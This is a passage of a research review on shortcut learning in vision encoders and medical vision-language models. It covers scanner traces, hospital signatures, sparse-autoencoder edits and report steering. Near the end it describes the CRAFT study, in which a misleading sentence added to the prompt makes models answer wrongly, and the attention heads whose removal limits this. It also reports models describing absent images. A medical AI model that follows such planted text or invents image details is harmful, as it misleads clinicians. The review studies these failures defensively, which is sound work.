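Encoders trained on everyday photographs pick up similar traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) used three measures to study the marks that cameras, lenses, resizing and JPEG compression leave in the pixels. They used natural images, not clinical ones, but the encoders they tested include CLIP and DINOv2, whose designs medical encoders such as MedCLIP and RAD-DINO share.

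| Measure | What the researchers do | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata prediction | Fit a linear probe to frozen activations to name the compression setting or camera | Whether the encoder encodes the trace |
| Semantic prediction | Classify each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours | Whether the encoder represents the content well |
| Semantic prediction distraction | Repeat the classification after changing which images share a trace | Whether the trace interferes with recognising the content |

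To measure distraction by compression, they give the test image and all images of the same class one setting, and images of other classes another. They then reverse the arrangement, so that the test image shares its setting with the wrong classes. The measure is the difference in accuracy:

distraction = | accuracy when the right class shares the setting − accuracy when the wrong classes share it |

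If accuracy is 80% in the favourable arrangement and 70% in the other, the distraction is 10 points. An encoder that ignored compression would have a distraction of zero. The camera can't be changed after a photograph is taken, so the researchers used photographs of the same subjects taken with different types of camera.

Distraction shows whether a nearest-neighbour classifier relies on the trace, not just whether the activation encodes it. The result may not hold for a trained classifier, because a nearest-neighbour classifier uses every direction in the activation, while a trained one could give the trace's direction no weight.

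Stojnić and colleagues suspected that encoders learn these traces because they correlate with content. They measured the correlation with Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated categories and 1 for a perfect match. It was 0.047 between JPEG settings and image classes in the standard ImageNet, and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version encoded more of the traces and were more easily affected by them. The two datasets differ in much besides compression, so this comparison alone is weak evidence for the explanation.

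The researchers therefore created the correlation themselves. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class, then compressed a chosen share of the images with their class's setting and the rest with a random one. When the share was zero, a probe could barely predict the setting from the trained network. As the share rose, the probe became more accurate and distraction increased. At high shares, the network also recognised ordinary images less well. The probe also became better at predicting resizing, camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. The network had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel-level signals in general.

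Captions can have the same effect. About 40 million images in LAION, a collection of captioned web images, come with camera data. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of these images into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then trained CLIP-type networks on three subsets of 6.4 million images each, in which the correlation between topic and camera data, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The subset with the strongest correlation produced the most distraction, and the one with the weakest tended to produce the least. The probe results were less clear, so measuring only what the encoder encodes would have missed much of the effect.

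Saving every file in the same format may not solve the problem either. Networks trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all compressed the same way, were about as sensitive to such traces as networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its training images.

### Reducing the traces without a dictionary

Stojnić and colleagues greatly reduced both kinds of sensitivity by randomly blurring images, changing their colours and converting them to grey during training. These changes could do more harm with medical images than with photographs, because blur might hide the thin edge of a collapsed lung, and colour can be evidence in skin and tissue images.

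One method for existing encoders adds a linear layer after the frozen network. Training alternates between teaching a probe to read the JPEG setting from the layer's output and teaching the layer to make the probe fail. Other loss terms keep the output close to the original activation and push apart images that share a setting. Although the training used only JPEG settings, the layer also reduced sensitivity to other processing and camera traces. Recognition of content stayed the same or improved slightly. Accuracy on unusual ImageNet pictures, such as sketches, often rose too, but it sometimes fell for DINOv2, which had been less sensitive to these traces to begin with.

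Such a layer may weaken a trace without deleting it. Suppose it multiplies an activation *z* by a matrix *M*. If *M* has an inverse, then for any linear classifier *w*

*w* · *z* = (*M*⁻ᵀ*w*) · (*Mz*)

A classifier with the weights *M*⁻ᵀ*w* would make exactly the same decisions on the new activations as the old classifier made on the original ones, including those based on the shortcut. The layer helps because it shrinks the trace so much that distance comparisons and ordinary training make little use of it. Training a new classifier on data like Zech and colleagues' most uneven sets would strongly favor magnifying the trace again. Even so, this method should be a baseline for any dictionary, because it needs labels for only one trace, and anyone can produce those by recompressing images.

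### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which each laboratory stains, mounts on glass and scans slightly differently. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found that pathology foundation models, encoders trained on very large collections of tissue images, retain a signature of the hospital. The signature survived stain normalisation, which adjusts an image's colours to a common standard, and appeared in several principal components of the activations. This suggests that erasing one direction would not be enough to remove it, but a single direction can contribute to several components, so the result isn't proof.

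A larger study by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, the company Aignostics and others appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. BIFOLD describes the study's benchmark, PathoROB, as containing about 100,000 image patches from 28 tissue and cancer classes and 34 medical centres. The researchers tested 20 encoders. Simple classifiers identified the medical centre from the encoders' activations with 88–98% accuracy. One model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

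The study scores each encoder with a robustness index. De Jong and colleagues had introduced the idea in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). For each image, it uses the *k* images with the most similar activations. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), which uses *k* = 25, describes the index as a ratio:

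original index = neighbours of the same class ÷ neighbours from the same centre

A value above 1 means that tissue type matters more than the centre. PathoROB's version runs from 0 to 1 and counts only neighbours that match in one respect but not the other:

PathoROB index = (same class, other centre) ÷ (same class, other centre + other class, same centre)

Suppose that among ten neighbours of a tumour image, four match it in both class and centre, three only in class, two only in centre and one in neither. The original index divides the seven class matches by the six centre matches, which gives 1.17. PathoROB's index divides the three class-only matches by the five neighbours that match in only one of the two, which gives 0.6. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

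On the original index, only one of ten encoders, Virchow2, scored above 1, and only slightly. The mistakes of classifiers built on these encoders traced back to images of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 encoders tested on PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Encoders trained on more data tended to do better (rank correlation 0.69), and BIFOLD also reports good results for models trained on images together with text reports. The activations of Phikon-v2 divide first by hospital, while those of Virchow2 divide first into normal tissue and tumour, then by hospital.

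The centre was easy to identify from the activations of all 20 encoders, so even those with a high index retain its signature. A high index means that the centre has less influence on which images the encoder represents as similar. One limitation of the formula is that an image whose neighbours all match it in both respects adds nothing to either count. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a different measure and finds that it ranks 20 encoders consistently across three benchmarks (correlation about 0.90).

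### What correction achieved

The PathoROB researchers also tried to repair the encoders without retraining them, by normalising stains in the images and applying batch correction, which adjusts activations to reduce systematic differences between centres. BIFOLD reports that such methods substantially reduced hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that combining the two did not eliminate the drop in performance either.

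Developers can also train the encoders further. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning ten encoders and measuring their robustness with PathoROB. A higher PathoROB index after fine-tuning would show that tissue type influences the activations more, but it would not measure the reduction in diagnostic errors at a new hospital.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used matched images of the same tissue, stained or scanned differently. A small update trained on public images made encoders more robust and improved their results on most other tasks. Matched images are easier to obtain in pathology than in radiology, because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on two machines, whereas a hospital has no good reason to X-ray a patient twice. The pairs resemble Fel and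 colleagues' pictures of one bird on two backgrounds, so researchers could use them to measure directly how a change of scanner shifts the activation.

Stain and scanner differences do not affect every task equally. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models were robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. These results are compatible with PathoROB's, because training on varied stains encourages a classifier to ignore the signature.

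### What dictionaries have added

Dictionary studies of pathology and brain encoders have found features that correlate with technical differences, and one study removed a visible artefact. None of the studies below removed a hospital or scanner effect.

Le, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 3,072 features on PLUTO, a small pathology encoder. Some features responded to particular cell types, others to surgical ink, blur, tissue folds or a red stain. They also compared activations on images from one scanner model, the GT450, with those from all other scanners, using Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread). For the features that best tracked five cell types, Cohen's *d* was moderate in early layers and close to zero in the last.

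Le and colleagues conclude that the encoder becomes robust to scanners. Their test supports a narrower claim, because they selected the features for their correlation with cell counts. A good plasma-cell feature should vary little between scanners even if many other features in the same layer respond only to the scanner. Ranking all 3,072 features by how much they differ between scanners would have tested the broader claim. Le and colleagues left switching features off to future work. A later evaluation of the same approach, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, also reports robustness to scanners in later layers, but notes that SAE features do not yet fully separate concepts.

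In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (June 2026), Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues switched off shortcut features. Their system, PICASSO, is a top-K sparse autoencoder for the Virchow2 encoder, trained on more than 120 million tissue patches. It has 40,960 features, 30 of which are active per patch. They found five features for tissue folds, which occur when a slice creases on the glass. They then trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds mostly appeared on normal tissue, and tested it on data in which folds appeared on tumours. The classifier detected 99.0% of tumours in data with the original pattern, but only 61.2% in the reversed data. Setting the five features to zero raised detection in the reversed data to 95.0% without retraining.

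This is a large effect, but sensitivity alone cannot show that the classifier now recognises tumours. In the training data, a fold suggested normal tissue, so its absence suggested a tumour. Switching off the fold features makes every patch resemble one without folds, which pushes all the answers towards "tumour". A classifier that had learned only about folds would then reach a sensitivity of 1.0 while calling all normal tissue malignant. Specificity on normal patches without folds would test whether the classifier can tell tumours from normal tissue, because the fold features there are already at zero and the edit cannot correct false alarms. Folds are also visible and have a specific location in the image, so the experiment is closer to the tests with written text than to a test of scanner effects.

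*GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on BrainIAC, an encoder for brain MRI scans, using 13,218 scans from an Alzheimer's disease study. An ordinary top-K SAE at layer 9 had only 23 live features out of 1,536. The researchers added a penalty that encourages scans with similar encoder activations to have similar feature values before the top-K step. This gives every feature a training signal, including those that top-K sets to zero, and 161 features stayed alive. The penalty could be a drawback in an audit, since it also encourages the dictionary to preserve similarity that comes partly from scans sharing a scanner.

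Nerrise and colleagues also had to deal with age, which correlates with almost every brain measurement and with Alzheimer's disease. They labelled features by a partial correlation, which measures how a feature *j* relates to a clinical variable *c* once the influence of age *a* is removed from both:

*ρ* = (*r<sub>jc</sub>* − *r<sub>ja</sub>r<sub>ca</sub>*) ÷ (√(1 − *r<sub>ja</sub>*²) √(1 − *r<sub>ca</sub>*²))

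Suppose a feature correlates 0.4 with the diagnosis and 0.6 with age, and age correlates 0.5 with the diagnosis. The partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.87) = 0.14, so most of the apparent link to the disease came from age. Without this correction, the method labelled no feature as related to Alzheimer's disease, because every feature correlated more strongly with age.

The same formula could correct for the hospital, but it fails under perfect confounding. If one hospital supplied all the patients and another all the healthy volunteers, *r<sub>ca</sub>* would be 1 and the formula would become zero divided by zero.

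At each layer, between 11 and 29 features correlated with the scanner's manufacturer, with the highest concentration in layers 10 to 12. Predictions of which patients with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's disease were best at layer 9 and worse in later layers. Nerrise and colleagues attribute the decline to scanner features and take this as a further reason to use layer 9. They did not test this explanation by switching those features off. Some of the features may also represent anatomy, since sites with different scanners can recruit different patients.

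How an SAE represents a site effect depends on its training images. If they all come from one scanner, training can store the scanner's average effect in *b*<sub>dec</sub>, the constant part of every reconstruction. The dictionary then has no feature for the effect, so comparing features will not reveal it. If the images come from several scanners, the effect varies between images and a feature can represent it. But a stain may alter cell nuclei and the surrounding tissue differently. The dictionary would then need several features, some of which would also respond to tissue.

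Hospitals usually record the site and the scanner, which gives researchers an advantage with these cues. They could select the features that differ most between scanners among images with the same diagnosis, switch them off and test the classifier at a hospital that contributed no training data. With slides scanned on two machines, they could also check whether the edit makes the two activations for each slide more alike. The baselines would be batch correction and a linear layer like the one Stojnić and colleagues trained.

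### Race, sex, age and diet

Networks can also easily identify patient attributes from medical images. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks that identified sex with an AUC of 0.96 and age group with at least 0.90. They then trained a network to diagnose heart failure using data in which patients with the condition were disproportionately older. Its AUC was only 0.66 on patients for whom that link did not hold. Transfer learning, in which the network starts from features learned for another task, raised the AUC to 0.84. The network could therefore find evidence of heart failure, but age had been easier to learn.

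Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that networks can identify patients' self-reported race, which radiologists do not normally read from an image (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*). The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms, including tests on data from other sources. Obvious explanations such as body mass index and the distribution of diseases did not account for this, as they predicted race with AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61 respectively. The signal persisted across different parts of the body and in images that contained only coarse or only fine detail, so masking one region or filtering out one scale would not remove it.

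A network can predict a patient attribute from a medical image even when the anatomy shown contains no information about it. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed this with a deliberately absurd task in *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*. Their networks predicted from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans (AUC 0.63) or beer (0.73). The networks used other information in the images that correlates with diet, such as traces of the clinic and the patient's sex and race. Preprocessing the images could not simply remove these cues, and a network prevented from using one could use another.

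That seems to conflict with the finding of Stojnić and colleagues that suppressing one trace also weakens others. The difference may be in how the cues appear in the pixels. Compression, resizing and camera settings all leave fine low-level signals, so one edit can affect them all. Clinic, sex and race can appear in different ways, so a network that loses one of these cues still has the others.

### When an attribute is both a proxy and evidence

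Removing a scanner trace should not make a perfect diagnosis less accurate, but removing age or sex might, because diseases vary with age and sex in how common they are and how they look. Signs of age, such as calcium in the arteries, can also be signs of disease, but age may indicate which hospital or ward a patient came from. An edit that makes the activation independent of age would remove both kinds of information.

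Nerrise and colleagues examined the 16 most frequently active features at layer 9 of the brain dictionary and linked five to Alzheimer's disease, six to sex and five to a gene that raises the risk of the disease. All 16 predicted who would develop Alzheimer's with an AUC of 0.746, while the five linked to the disease reached 0.720 on their own. The difference is small and could partly reflect the number of features, but it suggests that removing everything related to sex would discard some useful information. Measuring reconstruction or sparsity cannot determine whether a model should use that information, which is partly a medical and ethical question.

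In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether fairness corrections still work at new hospitals. They studied X-rays, skin images and eye images, including six chest X-ray datasets from different parts of the world. They confirmed that models use demographic shortcuts when they classify disease. Corrections during training could reduce the gaps in error rates between groups with little loss of accuracy, but only on data like the training data. Models among the fairest at their original hospital were often not among the fairest elsewhere.

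Suppose one group of patients mostly has X-rays from an old scanner that lowers disease scores by 0.2. A model can close the resulting gap between groups by recognising this group and adding 0.2 to that group's scores. At a hospital where everyone uses the same scanner, the model still adds 0.2, which creates a gap in the opposite direction. A model that does not recognise the group cannot make this mistake.

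Yang and colleagues found that the models that encoded demographic attributes least were often the fairest at new hospitals. This supports reducing what an encoder represents, and not only what a classifier uses. But the finding is a correlation across many trained models that also differed in other ways, so it does not show that erasing an attribute from one finished encoder would make it fairer. A low average fairness gap could also hide harm to a group for whom the attribute is real evidence.

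Later work suggests separating the technical part of the signal from the rest. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (2024), Lotter found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects networks' predictions of race. Correcting for these differences, without using anyone's race, reduced a known tendency to miss disease in underserved groups. The differences do not explain all of the race signal, but the result resembles the finding that chest drains explained much of a gap between men and women. In both cases, the researchers reduced a gap between groups by addressing a specific cue, without having to erase information about race or sex.

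## Radiology report generators and image question answering

In a report generator or a question-answering system, a language model combines the encoder's activations with the user's question, any clinical notes and what it learned from text. Removing a cue from the encoder can therefore help only if the cue came from the image and its removal changes the language model's output. In the experiments on written text, switching off text heads in the encoder corrected many CLIP classifications but raised the accuracy of text-generating systems by less than two points.

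### Changing one encoder feature in LLaVA

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on CLIP's Large encoder and used one to edit the activations that LLaVA receives. They placed it at the layer from which LLaVA takes its patch activations, so no later encoder layer could restore what an edit removed. This SAE had 65,536 features, 64 for each activation dimension.

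To judge whether a feature stands for one thing, they compared the images that activate it. Let *a<sub>n</sub>* be the feature's strength on image *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *s<sub>nm</sub>* the cosine similarity of images *n* and *m* according to a separate encoder, DINOv2. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

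MS = Σ *a<sub>n</sub>a<sub>m</sub>s<sub>nm</sub>* ÷ Σ *a<sub>n</sub>a<sub>m</sub>*

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on two photographs of koalas and 0.1 on a photograph of a truck. If the koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the truck photograph, the score is (0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01) ÷ 1.2 = 0.77. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature that is active on few images could never score close to 1. The best ones do, so the reported scores appear to be weighted averages.

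The best single neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best feature of an SAE no wider than the layer scored at least 0.57. In a study, 71 participants looked at the top images for two units and chose the more uniform set. Their choices agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases, and in 93.5% when the two units' scores were far apart.

Features with high scores are easier to name, but a grass feature can score as high as a cow feature, so the score cannot identify shortcuts. The score, like the clarity measure for text features, may also be less informative for X-rays because they look alike.

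Pach and colleagues then showed that editing the encoder can change generated text. They set one feature to a chosen strength in every patch and left the language model alone. When the prompt was a blank white image and a request for a short love poem, raising a "pencil" feature turned the poem into one about pencils. They also measured the effect on one-word answers, using CLIP's similarity between the answer and the images that most activate the edited feature. Across 1,000 features tested with a white image, the similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of ImageNet images and class names averaged 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the edit raised the similarity from about a quarter to three quarters of the way between those averages. Ten features tested on 1,000 ordinary photographs gave a similar result.

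The evidence for removing a concept is much weaker, since it consists of two example images. One showed knives and strawberries on a cutting board. As the researchers lowered the "knife" feature, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the strawberries. The other showed a laptop, which LLaVA first described as a computer monitor and then left out.

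These edits also went further than an ablation, because the researchers set the features to negative values, which the SAE never produces. Setting a strength *f* to *α* changes a patch's reconstruction by (*α* − *f*)*d*, where *d* is the feature's direction. Setting *α* = 0 removes the feature's contribution, while *α* = −5 also subtracts 5*d* from every patch that contained no knife. The result shows that the direction can suppress a word, but not that zeroing the feature would have been enough. LLaVA also received the edited reconstruction without the reconstruction error, so the fair comparison is with an unedited reconstruction.

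### Writing a report from the dictionary

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that used dictionary features to write radiology reports without a trained link between the encoder and the language model. Its SAE has 49,152 features and was trained on the class tokens of RAD-DINO, the chest X-ray encoder from the drain experiments. The SAE detects which features are active separately from measuring their strengths, which reduces the underestimation of those strengths that an L1 penalty causes.

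For each feature, a language model read the radiologists' reports on the images that most activated the feature and wrote a short description. For a new X-ray, the system used a language model to combine the descriptions of all active features into a report. The system scored 34.3 on a measure of agreement with the reference reports across 14 findings, compared with 22.5 for CheXagent, a fully trained model, and 25.5 for copying the report of the most similar training image. MAIRA-2, which was trained on far more data to generate reports, had a published score of 41.6.

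Removing a concept from such a report should be simple, because switching off a feature also removes its description from the list. But the language model can introduce a shortcut when it names a feature. Suppose a feature responds to chest drains, and most of its top images come from patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The reports on those images will mention both, so the language model may describe the feature as "pneumothorax with chest drain". The system would then report a pneumothorax for any patient with a drain, even if the encoder had separated the two perfectly. Correcting the description would fix this, since the feature itself is sound.

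Abdulaal and colleagues added and removed a pacemaker feature in the encoder's class token, then gave the edited token to a generative model trained to turn such tokens back into X-rays. The pacemaker appeared or disappeared in the regenerated image. This supports their interpretation of the feature, but they did not measure how the edit changed a report. The edit would not affect MAIRA-2, because that model uses RAD-DINO's patch activations and not its class token.

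### Editing the language model instead

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, placed the SAE after the encoder, inside the language model that writes the report. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the middle layer of MAIRA-2. A second language model described each feature, and they tested whether the description predicted when the feature would be active on new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on this test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is the level of guessing, and 46% scored below 0.5.

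One of the clearest features, with a score of 0.96, concerned the placement or removal of chest tubes. But the model that described the features received only text, so this feature may respond more to sentences about tubes than to tubes in the image. Bouzid and colleagues added or subtracted selected feature directions at every token while MAIRA-2 wrote its report, and had a language model judge whether the intended content changed and whether anything else did. They report mixed success that varied by feature.

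Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who describe their 2026 work as the first to steer medical report generation with an SAE although Bouzid's team had published ten months earlier, selected features by their effect on errors. Their error counts came from GREEN, a language model that compares a generated report with the radiologist's and counts false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severities, among other errors. For each of about 500 candidate features per layer, they calculated

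*Δ<sub>j</sub>* = mean over reports of (errors with feature *j* switched off − errors with it left on)

separately for each type of error. A negative value made the feature a candidate for suppression, and a positive value a candidate for boosting. While the model wrote, the edit set the suppressed features to zero, doubled the boosted ones and added only the resulting difference to the activations of four layers.

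The screen used only 100 reports, so individual rankings are uncertain. In the layer the researchers examined most closely, one of the strongest features for wrong locations had a *Δ* of −0.09, or nine fewer errors in 100 reports. The final results are more reliable because they fixed all settings before running the 3,314 test cases.

| Model | Composite score | Reported relative gain | GREEN score | CheXbert score |
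|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 31.5 → 33.2 | 5.4% | 27.7 → 28.8 | 47.7 → 50.3 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 33.3 → 35.7 | 7.2% | 28.5 → 31.4 | 53.3 → 52.6 |
| CheXOne | 25.0 → 29.2 | 17.0% | 22.3 → 24.9 | 35.5 → 38.7 |

The composite weights GREEN at 40%, a comparison of clinical terms and their relations at 30%, CheXbert (which compares the findings that two reports mention) at 20%, and similarity of wording at 10%. LLaVA-Rad's CheXbert score fell slightly. CheXOne's 17.0% gain in the composite is inconsistent with its component scores, because a weighted sum cannot grow by a larger percentage than all of its components, and the largest component gain was 11.7%. Recalculating the composite from the published components gives a rise from 26.6 to 29.2, or about 10%.

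Fewer errors did not drive the improvement in RadVLM. The edit removed 654 missing findings but added 1,112 false findings, 168 wrong locations and 72 wrong severities. After small drops in two other categories, the total rose by 635, from 15,379 to 16,014. GREEN can still improve because of how it scores a report:

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + errors)

A report with three matched findings and five errors scores 3/8 = 0.375. If the edit turns one missing finding into a match and adds two false findings, the report has four matches and six errors, and its score rises to 4/10 = 0.40.

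Nooralahzadeh and colleagues interpret the trade-off as more complete reporting with some repeated stock phrases, and argue that missing a finding is often worse than adding one. Their evidence is the text that most activates the features, which does not show that the added findings are harmless. An invented pneumothorax, for example, could lead to an unnecessary procedure. The trade-off was more favourable on a second collection, IU-Xray, where the same edit reduced missing findings by 850 and total errors by 713.

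The team also compared the three models by the types of error that their top 100 features influenced. The overlap was 65–75% for features worth boosting and 41–58% for features worth suppressing. On a second similarity measure, the suppressed features of LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne scored only 0.25, while boosted features scored 0.91 or higher for every pair of models. The paper states that the uncertainty ranges for boosted and suppressed features never overlap, but on the first measure they do for RadVLM and CheXOne. Boosted features still matched more closely than suppressed ones in every pair, so a list of features to suppress needs retesting on each new model.

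### Why an error-linked feature need not be a shortcut

Suppressing a feature can reduce errors because the feature carries a shortcut or because it produces error-prone phrasing. One of the features suppressed in RadVLM was most active on the lists of absent findings that end many reports, which the model may generate without any cue from the image. To show that a feature carries a shortcut, a researcher would have to change the cue in the image and check that the feature responds and that the false statement depends on the feature.

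The screen can also give a mixed result for a real shortcut. Suppose all 100 patients in the screening set have chest drains, 80 of them also have a pneumothorax, and a drain feature makes the model report a pneumothorax in every case. Switching it off removes 20 false findings but, if the model has no other evidence, creates 80 missing ones. Then *Δ* is −0.2 for false findings and +0.8 for missing findings, so the feature is a candidate for both lists. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suppress any feature that ends up on both, which here would remove the shortcut but add a net 60 errors. Neither value of *Δ* shows which patients' reports improve or get worse, because each count covers every finding in the report. Counting errors separately for each combination of drain and pneumothorax would show this, as worst-group accuracy does for classifiers.

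### Answers that come from the text

In a generative system, an answer can also depend on a shortcut that never passes through the vision encoder. The two routes look like this:

image → vision encoder → **encoder edit** → patch activations → language model → answer

question, clinical notes → word vectors → language model → answer

Suppose a drain adds 1.0 to the score for "pneumothorax", the lungs subtract 0.5, and the wording of the question adds 1.5. The total is 2.0, and the model answers yes. Removing the drain from the patch activations lowers the total to 1.0, and the model still answers yes. Real language models do not simply add these contributions, but editing the encoder cannot directly change the question's words or the associations the language model has learned with them.

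*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks with the images removed, without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy, and they often described details of the absent images. The medical benchmarks were among the most vulnerable to being answered without images. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried, so asking a model to guess can underestimate how well it can answer from text alone.

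A ratio of this kind needs to be compared with chance. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with images and 50% by guessing without them keeps two thirds of its accuracy even if it uses no textual shortcut.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it outscored every leading multimodal system and the radiologists' average. Because it could not see the images, it must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options. On such a benchmark, editing a vision encoder could destroy useful visual information without visibly lowering accuracy.

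As a remedy, the team deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left 23–26% of the questions in each of three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on the 2,000-question medical benchmark fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. Some questions are deleted only because a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of questions.

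A model may give the same answer with and without an image even if it used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the label it gets from comparing the two answers as a proxy for whether the model ignored the image, and tests whether a probe can recover that label from the model's activations. A successful probe could flag suspicious answers, but it would reproduce any errors in the proxy.

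### Similar images and reworded questions

Replacing the image is a more demanding test than removing it, because the model still receives a plausible picture. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) found that swapping in a similar image lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48–61 points on general ones. The medical figure may exaggerate how much the models neglect images. Each replacement image had a different recorded answer, but that answer appears to be for the replacement image's own question, so the original answer could still be correct after the swap. For example, two X-rays can have different recorded answers and still both show a normal heart.

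They also tested four versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on 400 medical questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks.

| Version | Real image | Blank image | Image patches shuffled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Trained on medical text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Trained on medical images and questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
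| Rewarded for changing its answer when the image changes | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

The version trained on images gained 2.3 points when tested with real images but 20.3 points when tested without images, so training on image questions can strengthen a model's textual shortcuts. The last version, which Zafar and colleagues designed to prevent this, was the most accurate, but it gave the same answer to real and shuffled images in 69.8% of cases, compared with 51.8% for the original. Some of its training data also came from the benchmarks used in the test. Its higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it relies more on the image.

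*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tests whether models change their answers when a question about the same X-ray is reworded. The benchmark pairs 26,850 questions with 92,856 rephrasings that another language model judged equivalent. A model might answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" The share of answers that flipped ranged from 3% to 37% across nine models and three collections.

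Consistent answers did not guarantee that a model used the image. The researchers replaced the X-rays with grey images in 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present. MedGemma-27B, the most consistent of three models on these questions, kept 85.0% of its answers, while the smaller MedGemma-4B kept 66.4%. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because a model that answers no for a grey image would also be correct to answer no for a healthy patient. Swapping in another patient's X-ray changed 19.6% of the larger model's answers and 30.8% of the smaller one's, which also suggests that the larger model depended less on the image.

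Sadanandan and Behzadan traced some of the flips to one SAE feature in MedGemma-4B's language model. The feature was strongly active on formal questions such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" and barely active on casual ones such as "Big heart?" Removing the change in this feature reversed 23 of 158 clear flips. Setting the feature to zero for every question reduced flips on one collection from 15.6% to 10.8%, but also lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off random features had no effect.

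Rewriting every question in one fixed form, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", reduced flips to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Adding the dictionary edit reduced flips further, to 9.2%. The edit worked because the researchers had made it in the language model, where the wording has its effect.

### A sentence that overrides the image

Misleading text can also enter through clinical notes. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) paired each question with the correct image but added a sentence supporting a wrong answer. They placed it at the start of the prompt, before the question or just before the answer. The table shows how often four of the models followed the sentence on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, before and after the researchers switched off selected attention heads.

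| Model | At the start | Before the question | Before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B | 33.3% → 15.4% | 44.6% → 14.4% | 98.2% → 70.3% |
| Hulu-Med 14B | 13.8% → 8.6% | 10.6% → 6.9% | 24.2% → 16.8% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 30.3% → 9.1% | 21.7% → 7.4% | 60.6% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% → 11.9% | 16.2% → 7.5% | 58.0% → 34.0% |

To find these heads, Zhu and colleagues switched off one head at a time and selected those whose removal reduced the influence of the misleading sentence without harming answers to ordinary questions. Fewer than 1% of heads met both criteria, and all of them were in the language model. Switching off the same number of random heads helped little and sometimes made the problem worse.

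A separate group of heads in later layers made the models more likely to answer when the important part of an image was hidden. Switching these heads off raised the share of appropriate "unknown" answers from 37.9% to 65.2% for the smallest Hulu-Med model on another benchmark, SLAKE. The repair was again in the language model. Answering when the relevant part is hidden is similar to the behaviour that Asadi's team observed with missing images.

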